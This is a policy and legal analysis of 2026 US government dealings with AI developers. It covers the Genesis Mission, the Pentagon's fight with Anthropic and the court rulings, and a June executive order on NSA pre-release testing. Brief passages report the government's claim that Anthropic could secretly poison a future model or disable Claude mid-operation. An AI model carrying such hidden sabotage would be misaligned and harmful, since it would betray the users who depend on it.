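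The August deadline mattered most. On 24 June the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle it had designed with AI and 3D printing, and called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform. On 22 July the department showed the platform at a conference in Washington. Users could choose a commercial model, generate an access key and start work without a separate purchase. But FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience saw a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees, and that the 278 winning research teams did not yet have access.

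The order required the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so the department can reasonably claim it met the deadline a month early, though someone who expected a finished service by August could just as reasonably disagree.

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) marked the anniversary by reporting that the program had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and that a new supercomputer, Lux, had come online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in under a year. The fact sheet does not establish whether the president received the separate report due that day.

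#### Money and openness

Funding is the program's main weakness. About 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, yet Gil said in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) that money was limiting what the program could achieve. Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft recommended at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress had not agreed on a final figure by early December. Gil also said that preparing old datasets for AI would still take a huge effort.

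Most of the projects are civilian. The largest award announced in July, $60 million over three years, is for building nuclear power facilities faster and more cheaply. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reported in August that the department has also asked for advice on developing open-weight models. The government could hardly keep such a model secret. Aires Tide belongs to the national-security side of the program. The department had also asked companies for ideas on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", and those projects are more likely to need classified data.

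### When a company's own work changes status

A company can be described as "working with the national laboratories" in at least three different situations, and the legal consequences depend on which one applies.

Laboratories usually use a model that a company has already built. Venado and the Genesis platform's selection of commercial models are both examples. Any secrecy covers only the laboratory's copy and what its staff do with it, as with the Pentagon's classified copies.

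The company's position can change much more if it trains a model on a laboratory's machines. Under a proprietary user agreement, if it uses its own data and an unclassified computer, it can keep the results and sell them as usual. Under a CRADA, the government gets a license to the inventions and perhaps a right to use the weights. Training on classified data is the clearest way laboratory work could give a developer's own model national-security status, because the resulting model will probably be classified. The company could then use it only with cleared staff and could not release it to the public.

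A CRADA might also make patent secrecy easier to impose, because it gives the government a nonexclusive license to every invention. If such a license counts as a property interest, which was still unsettled in 1980, agencies could use the easier test for secrecy orders. A company may not avoid this by declining to file for patents, since the model agreement lets the laboratory, and then the department, seek a patent on an invention the company chooses not to pursue.

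Finally, a company might lease federal land next to a laboratory and build its own data center there. As landlord, the government could control who enters the site and might ask for a share of the computing as rent, but the lease alone would not classify the models trained there. The government may also object to foreign engineers working near a laboratory that holds nuclear material, and a company that had spent billions of dollars on the site would find it hard to leave if the government later made further demands.

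Public evidence from Genesis so far mostly shows laboratories using companies' models. The order allows for large training runs on the platform, but the models it describes are for particular sciences. Venado's 2,560 chips are also far fewer than a frontier developer uses to train a new general-purpose model. Developers have little technical reason to move their main training runs to the laboratories while their own data centers are so much larger.

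### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, a year before the Genesis order, it recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. This proposal was much closer than the Genesis order to a national project to build advanced AI. The commission wanted the government to offer leading AI and cloud companies long-term contracts and to give the project's orders priority over those of other customers.

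Genesis draws the same comparison but has a different goal and different funding. The commission wanted to build a more powerful general model than anyone had. Gil describes Genesis as using AI "for science, for engineering", and has complained that people focus too much on the AI. The commission's project would have made the government the main customer for frontier development, whereas under Genesis the companies develop the models at their own expense and contribute access to them.

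Neither the commission's plan nor Genesis closely resembles the original Manhattan Project. In the 1940s the government paid for the factories, owned what they produced and kept the whole project secret, even though private firms such as Du Pont did much of the work. The commission proposed to pay companies without taking them over, and Genesis gives students and outside businesses ways to use its platform. A true Manhattan Project for AI would have to put the main training runs under government ownership or direction, and would probably have to keep them secret.

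#### Arguments for state-led development

Security is probably the best reason to do this. If a model could give its owner a decisive military advantage, its weights would be worth stealing, and a government can vet staff and guard buildings in ways that a company finds difficult, as the weapons laboratories have done for decades. A single project would also have fewer copies of the weights to protect.

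State control could also make development safer. Competing companies have a reason to cut testing short because a rival may release first. A single national project would not face that pressure from domestic rivals and could stop a training run without losing customers. Supporters can add that decisions this important should belong to elected officials, who answer to the public, rather than to company directors, who mostly answer to investors.

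#### Arguments against it

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent on security. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite the secrecy, and a single AI project would be an obvious target for every foreign intelligence service. A single project would also move the race from companies to countries. If Washington announced that it was racing to build the most powerful AI, Beijing would have a strong reason to do the same, and both governments would be under pressure to skip the tests that a single project was supposed to protect. The commission's proposal is especially open to this objection because it presented the program as a race from the start.

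Secrecy would also weaken the argument about democratic control. Voters cannot judge a project they are not allowed to know about, and the officials who ran it would hold an unusual amount of power. Congress could supervise it through closed committees, but outside researchers would lose most of their chances to find faults in the models.

The work is also harder to separate from civilian life than bomb-making was. There was no civilian demand for plutonium in 1943, while frontier models already have an enormous number of civilian users. Scientists then knew roughly what a finished weapon had to do, but AI researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence, so it is unclear when the project would be over. The project would also lose most of its foreign researchers if it became secret.

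A partial version is easier to defend. The government could run a secret project on one dangerous capability, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and leave general-purpose models to the companies. This would limit cost and disruption, but it would work only if that capability could be kept out of commercial models, which tend to improve at many things at once.

For now, the answer may depend on funding. A government project at the frontier would need, each year, many times the $1.2 billion that both chambers of Congress refused to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. If the companies funded the project instead, they would expect to keep control of what they had paid for.

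## The 2026 attempt to compel Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits on its use. It never issued a DPA order. Instead it declared the company a supply-chain risk and excluded it from defense work. Hegseth used two statutes to do this. By the end of September, one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the government.

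### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was otherwise looser than the one for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

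In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to add it, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

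Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet, and a mistake could kill people. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to obey the law gives Americans little protection, because much of what worried Anthropic might be legal.

The Pentagon did not think a supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to that, but the call would have been necessary only for uses the contract already banned. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in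 operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the DPA to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

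President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man mentioned the DPA, though Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the phase-out.

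### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress has extended the DPA many times since 1950. When Hegseth made his threat, the latest extension ran through September 2026, so any order after that would depend on a further renewal. President Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but he used only its information-gathering powers, to make developers report on training and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which gives the president much stronger powers:

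- **Priority:** he can require a company to fill defense orders before any others.
- **Compelled acceptance:** he can require a company that he finds capable of the work to accept a contract and perform it.
- **Allocation:** he can decide who receives goods, services and the use of facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires.

Agencies use the priority power regularly, including for software. Courts have rarely had to rule on the other two powers. The government used its allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that it has barely used that power since.

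Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. The department can override both exceptions.

How far these powers reach depends on what the government demands. The ratings below are estimates because no court has ruled on any such demand to an AI developer.

| Demand | Priority | Compelled acceptance | Allocation |
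|---|---|---|---|
| Faster access to the existing service | Strong | Strong, if the company refuses an ordinary order | Seldom necessary |
| The existing model without usage limits | Doubtful, because the buyer rejects the usual terms | Uncertain | The government's best argument |
| A retrained model | Weak | Doubtful | Doubtful |

#### Faster access

A priority order would let the government get access to Claude before other customers, but the dispute with Anthropic was not about speed. Priority would matter most when computing power was scarce. It would help much less with a copy on a classified network, where the Pentagon's own security testing can cause long delays.

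#### Access without usage limits

The government could argue that Claude without the two limits is the same product on different terms. Facts that emerged in court support this. The limits existed only in the contract, so removing them would not have required any engineering. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see how people used it or stop them.

Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its product. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says it has never supplied a model to anyone without a usage policy. On that view, the government would be demanding a new product. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency read the Act more broadly.

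Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the allocation power favors the government because the words "upon such conditions" are so broad. But the history of the power favors Anthropic. When the government allocated copper, it decided who would get a scarce material. Deleting a clause from Anthropic's contract would not move Claude from one customer to another, so a court might doubt that it counts as allocation.

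Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorize steps of great importance, and the Supreme Court had just struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine is less of an obstacle here than it was for the tariffs, because Congress plainly intended the DPA to let presidents direct private companies. The government would probably have had a slight advantage on this demand.

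An order would have changed less in practice than the argument suggests. The Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. It mainly lacked permission to use that copy for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if it had gained permission, Claude might have refused some requests because of how Anthropic had trained it.

#### A retrained model

To remove those refusals, the government might have demanded that Anthropic train a different version, which looks much more like ordering a new product. The government does have a textual argument, because the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. It could also point out that Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov models for national-security customers, and that these models handled classified material the commercial version might refuse. A court could therefore see another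 government version as something the company ordinarily supplies.

Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government such power. The government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA than the FBI had under the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps. But it would also face a First Amendment argument that it would not face over contract terms. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove the model's refusals to help with surveillance might force the company to express values it rejects. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept this argument.

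The government would also have had to trust a model that Anthropic's engineers had retrained unwillingly. It later told the courts that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models. If officials believed that, they had good reason not to order the retraining.

A company that defies a DPA order risks criminal penalties. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, therefore expected Anthropic to obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend any order. Hegseth would not have needed to win that case if the threat alone had made Anthropic comply, but the company did not give in.

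### The two designations

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The company received both designation letters the next day. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing that they were "very close".

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defense authorization act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
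| Acts that create a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
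| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Court of appeals in Washington |

Both statutes let the secretary exclude a supplier from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, though section 3252 covers only work on national-security systems. Neither lets him ban all private dealings with the supplier. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Hegseth's ban, if enforced literally, would have barred Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, from supplying the cloud computing on which Anthropic depends. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a law. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban in Hegseth's post.

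Trump's order to other agencies had no clear statutory basis either. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* by the law firm Wiley, the government had not issued a wider exclusion order under the 2018 Act as of spring 2026. Many agencies had followed Trump's post anyway. The Treasury dropped Anthropic's products, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks in 2024, told the company to stop work.

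Congress wrote both statutes to guard against hidden sabotage. Its examples in 2018 were Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Before Anthropic, the only publicly known order under either law concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, and it covered only intelligence contracts.

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's limits amounted to an "operational veto", and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation unlawful but accepted that the Pentagon had a real concern about reliability. A supplier that can restrict what the armed forces do during a war could become a single point of failure, whatever its motives.

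A buyer with that concern can normally choose another supplier. The government replied that switching suppliers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since Claude often reached the Pentagon inside other companies' products. That point is sensible, but it is not in Michael's memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

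### Anthropic's victory in California

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the section 3252 designation. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other models. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

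On 27 August Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic. Her ruling relied partly on how the technology works. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model inside a classified system, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute this. It had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and now argued that the company might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

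Lin replied that almost any technology supplier could try to hide something in an update. She held that without evidence of such intent, Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which covers sabotage by an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written this one instead, while negotiating the contract. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he had not discussed any.

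She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by denying Anthropic due process, since it gave the company no chance to respond before the designation, and by punishing it for its public criticism, contrary to the First Amendment. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had lost its position because it refused a contract term, and that it would have been treated the same if it had refused without speaking publicly.

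The evidence on that question is mixed. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown when Anthropic "began engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is hard to read as a complaint about contract terms alone. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about terms. He threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected "all lawful uses". Lin answered that no official had called the company a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. That timing makes retaliation the more likely explanation for the severity of the measures, though not for the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude, which Lin accepted it was free to make.

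Lin, like Endrias and Rozenshtein, saw a contradiction in threatening to compel Anthropic under the DPA and then calling it a danger. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the government's concern was reliability. An army that badly needs a product may therefore fear depending on a supplier that can limit its use. A DPA order would have addressed that fear by removing the limits, while the designation did so by removing the supplier. This reasoning does not fit the theory of secret sabotage on which the government finally relied, because compulsion would give a hostile supplier more reason to sabotage its product.

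Lin sided with the government on one claim, finding that Anthropic had not shown clearly enough that Trump lacked any authority to order agencies to stop using its technology. But because of the constitutional violations, she still blocked agencies from carrying out the order.

### The appeals court in Washington

The designation under section 4713 stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the order came from Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later decided the whole case. In a passage that MeriTalk quoted, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. For contractors,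 this order mattered more than the injunction in California because they still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if a model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described the judges as doubtful about the company's case. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Henderson dissented.

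The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This need not contradict Lin's finding that the company had no access to deployed models, because Anthropic acknowledges in its brief that it can shape a model before delivery. The courts disagree mainly about whether that ordinary power, combined with a dispute about terms, makes a supplier a risk.

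The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the difference. Section 3252 is about an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system. Section 4713 uses the milder word "manipulate", and when Anthropic described that section, it used its own phrase, "hostile actors", rather than quoting the statute. In a loose sense, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how the model works. But that reading would make every AI developer a potential supply-chain risk. OpenAI would arguably be a greater risk than Anthropic, because it runs its own filters while the Pentagon uses its models.

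The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim. In the summary given by the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech. The two courts do conflict on this point, because both judged the same officials' motives in the same week.

Anthropic had another argument that applied only to section 4713. Hegseth had declared an urgent threat to skip the required 30 days' notice, yet he let the military keep using Claude for up to six months. That long transition makes the missing notice hard to justify, since the 30 days could have run while the Pentagon was replacing Claude. The threat could still have been urgent if removing Claude suddenly would have endangered troops.

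Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The decision did not overturn Lin's judgment, which concerned a different statute and the wider bans. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon work but could still deal with other agencies, and defense contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon business.

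CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer be sure what counted as a risk. In October Anthropic asked all the circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

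Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant to address. The objection is good if the statutory words are ambiguous, but judges who think they are clear may see no need to look further. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak support for that prediction without a count of the similar requests the court turned down.

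### Exclusion as a form of pressure

The government never tested whether it could compel a frontier developer to do defense work. Instead, it chose a measure that moved Anthropic's work away from defense. The Pentagon canceled the company's 2025 prototype agreement, gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and by September had moved most of its classified AI work to other models.

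The threat of exclusion can still pressure a company into accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the consequences of working with it. The government answered that the company had continued to grow, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting it. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to get an injunction.

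The effect on Anthropic's competitors is harder to establish. By 25 February, before the designation, xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and other leading developers had agreed to them for unclassified work. Google signed its classified agreement two months after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but it also had commercial reasons to sign. Endrias and Rozenshtein described the government's approach as the possible start of a "partial nationalization" of AI. That overstates what happened, since the government took no shares, model weights or control of research. Their narrower warning that other developers might no longer dare to negotiate is more plausible.

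Meanwhile, other parts of the government were getting Anthropic's help without compelling it. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave some agencies access. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA were already using it. After her August ruling, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*) that the company still wanted to work with the government on national security.

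Even if courts upheld a Defense Production Act order, the Pentagon would have reason to prefer Anthropic's voluntary help. It could have kept using its existing copy of Claude against the company's wishes, but that copy would not have improved. Better versions require new training by Anthropic's researchers, and the president can compel a company to perform a contract more easily than he can stop its researchers from resigning.

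## Classified testing under the June 2026 executive order

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also relies on developers to volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release. The NSA has the main role in deciding which models qualify. Officials had grown worried in the spring, when Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, as saying that Amodei had told Washington he "had created a cyber weapon".

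The government was already testing some models. In early May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The main reported difference is that the May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model instead of 30. The Executive Brief's *Trump's AI Order lets government pick which tech winners get early access* points out that the shorter period leaves less time for thorough vetting. But 90 days would have been a serious burden for developers. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and was close to releasing its successor,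 Astra, by early September, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than Sol's time as the company's best model.

### What the order provides

The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce two things, in consultation with other officials. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework through which developers could:

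- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Early access makes sense because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is less dangerous if the hospital can use it before attackers do.

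The order is less clear about the NSA director's power than most accounts suggest. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and provides that the director shall make "such a determination". Read literally, the order lets the director set the threshold but leaves open who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Several commentators think the director does both, and that is probably how the order works in practice, since the NSA will know the test best. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch the NSA's mistakes.

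### Following a model through the process

Suppose a company with no government customers wants to know whether the order covers a model it is training, which has become very good at finding software flaws. In Europe, it could compare the model's training compute with a published number, but under the order both the test and the threshold are secret. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* therefore advises developers of such models to expect to have to ask the government. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so waiting for the government to reply may delay the model's release.

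The government then assesses the model and shares assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the company could learn that its model is covered without learning why. If the detailed results are classified, the engineers best able to reduce the danger may lack the clearances to see them.

If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days. Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), citing people briefed on the unpublished framework, reports that the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. The order requires protection for the company's confidential information and intellectual property. But the testers' findings may be government secrets, particularly if they use the model to discover an unknown flaw in widely used software.

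The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, whether officials can ask for more time, or what happens if they don't finish in time. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes letting the company release the model when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains its reasons. She also proposes letting companies appeal. Both changes would give companies some protection against an indefinite delay without revealing how the NSA tests models.

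Even if the review ends on time, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before release to trusted partners and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. The company and the government choose the partners together, so a disagreement over the list could cause another delay. After the release to partners, the company needs no approval under the order to release the model to everyone.

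Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, since developers often add safeguards late. It also means the process can affect a model's launch date and first customers more than its training.

### Can a voluntary process bind?

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A White House official cited the order in July when denying that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (July 2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

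The disclaimer protects companies less than that statement implies. It limits only what officials can do under section 3, and another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export rules to require a license for two new Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it to hold officials to the 30 days.

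OpenAI's experience that month is the best evidence that a voluntary process can bind companies in practice. On 26 June the company said it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI cooperated but objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default". In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, it said such restrictions keep the best tools from users, including the people who defend networks. The restrictions lasted about two weeks.

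De Mooy thinks developers probably complied that summer because resisting would have hurt them more. This is plausible, since OpenAI had just seen Anthropic take two models offline. However, the government made its request before the framework existed, so the episode shows how much pressure the administration could apply but not how it would behave under written rules. OpenAI also cooperated because it wanted to help shape a repeatable process for later releases.

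The administration's influence over customers may have grown after that. CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding which organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the users through their own cybersecurity programs. De Mooy put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in early August and noted that the government had published no selection criteria, so a company left off the list has no obvious way to find out why.

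Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, made a different objection. According to Breaking Defense, he argued that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all", because a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. That is true of models the NSA can already use, but the agency can hardly test an unreleased model on a company's own servers unless the company gives it access. A developer willing to risk the administration's reaction can therefore still avoid a label before release.

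The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If the leading companies do this routinely, customers and insurers may come to expect it, and a developer that skips the review will have to explain why, even though no law requires the review.

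### What the government had delivered by October

The deadline for the benchmarks and the framework was 1 August. Two days later, an official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The statement did not mention the classified benchmarks, so it does not establish that the NSA had finished them.

The White House then declined to publish the framework, although the order does not classify it. The official told Axios that leaving something unclassified did not commit the White House to sharing it widely. Staff went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft, had not seen the details before that meeting.

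According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because nobody can recall open weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. The government could not have forced foreign developers to submit their open models, but it could have invited American developers to do so.

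There is little public evidence of which developers have joined. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to federal testing within three days of the order. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". The Astra review is the clearest known case of a developer using the process after the framework was complete.

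| Company | Publicly known involvement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed in June to testing before release; commented on the draft framework; put Astra through a voluntary review |
| Anthropic | Commented on the draft; attended the August briefing |
| Google | Commented on the draft; has a separate testing agreement with the Commerce Department |
| Microsoft | Attended the August briefing; has a separate Commerce agreement |
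| xAI | Has a separate Commerce agreement |
| Nvidia | Sent staff to the August briefing |

Neither attending a briefing nor signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits a company to submitting its models. The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a separate document.

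Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to every model, but he did not name any companies in the testing program. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or getting a model for security testing of classified networks. It adds that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

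No model is publicly known to have received the covered designation. OpenAI placed Astra at its "critical" level for cyber capabilities, but that is the company's own label, not the NSA's. The order does not require the government to announce designations, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that none exists.

Conner (2026) noted in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description is fair for GPT-5.6, because the administration approved the customers. It is harder to defend for Astra without knowing whether OpenAI could have ignored the government's advice.

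### Secrecy and fairness

Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. Publishing the hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and it might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or broad capabilities. Computing power alone would be a poor test, since a little further training can make a model much better at hacking. As a first screen, though, it would at least let most developers know that the classified testing doesn't apply to them.

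Companies outside the process have the most to lose from the current arrangement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer far behind the frontier probably loses little by missing the review, but one that is catching up is at a disadvantage because it must plan a release without knowing rules that its larger rivals have read.

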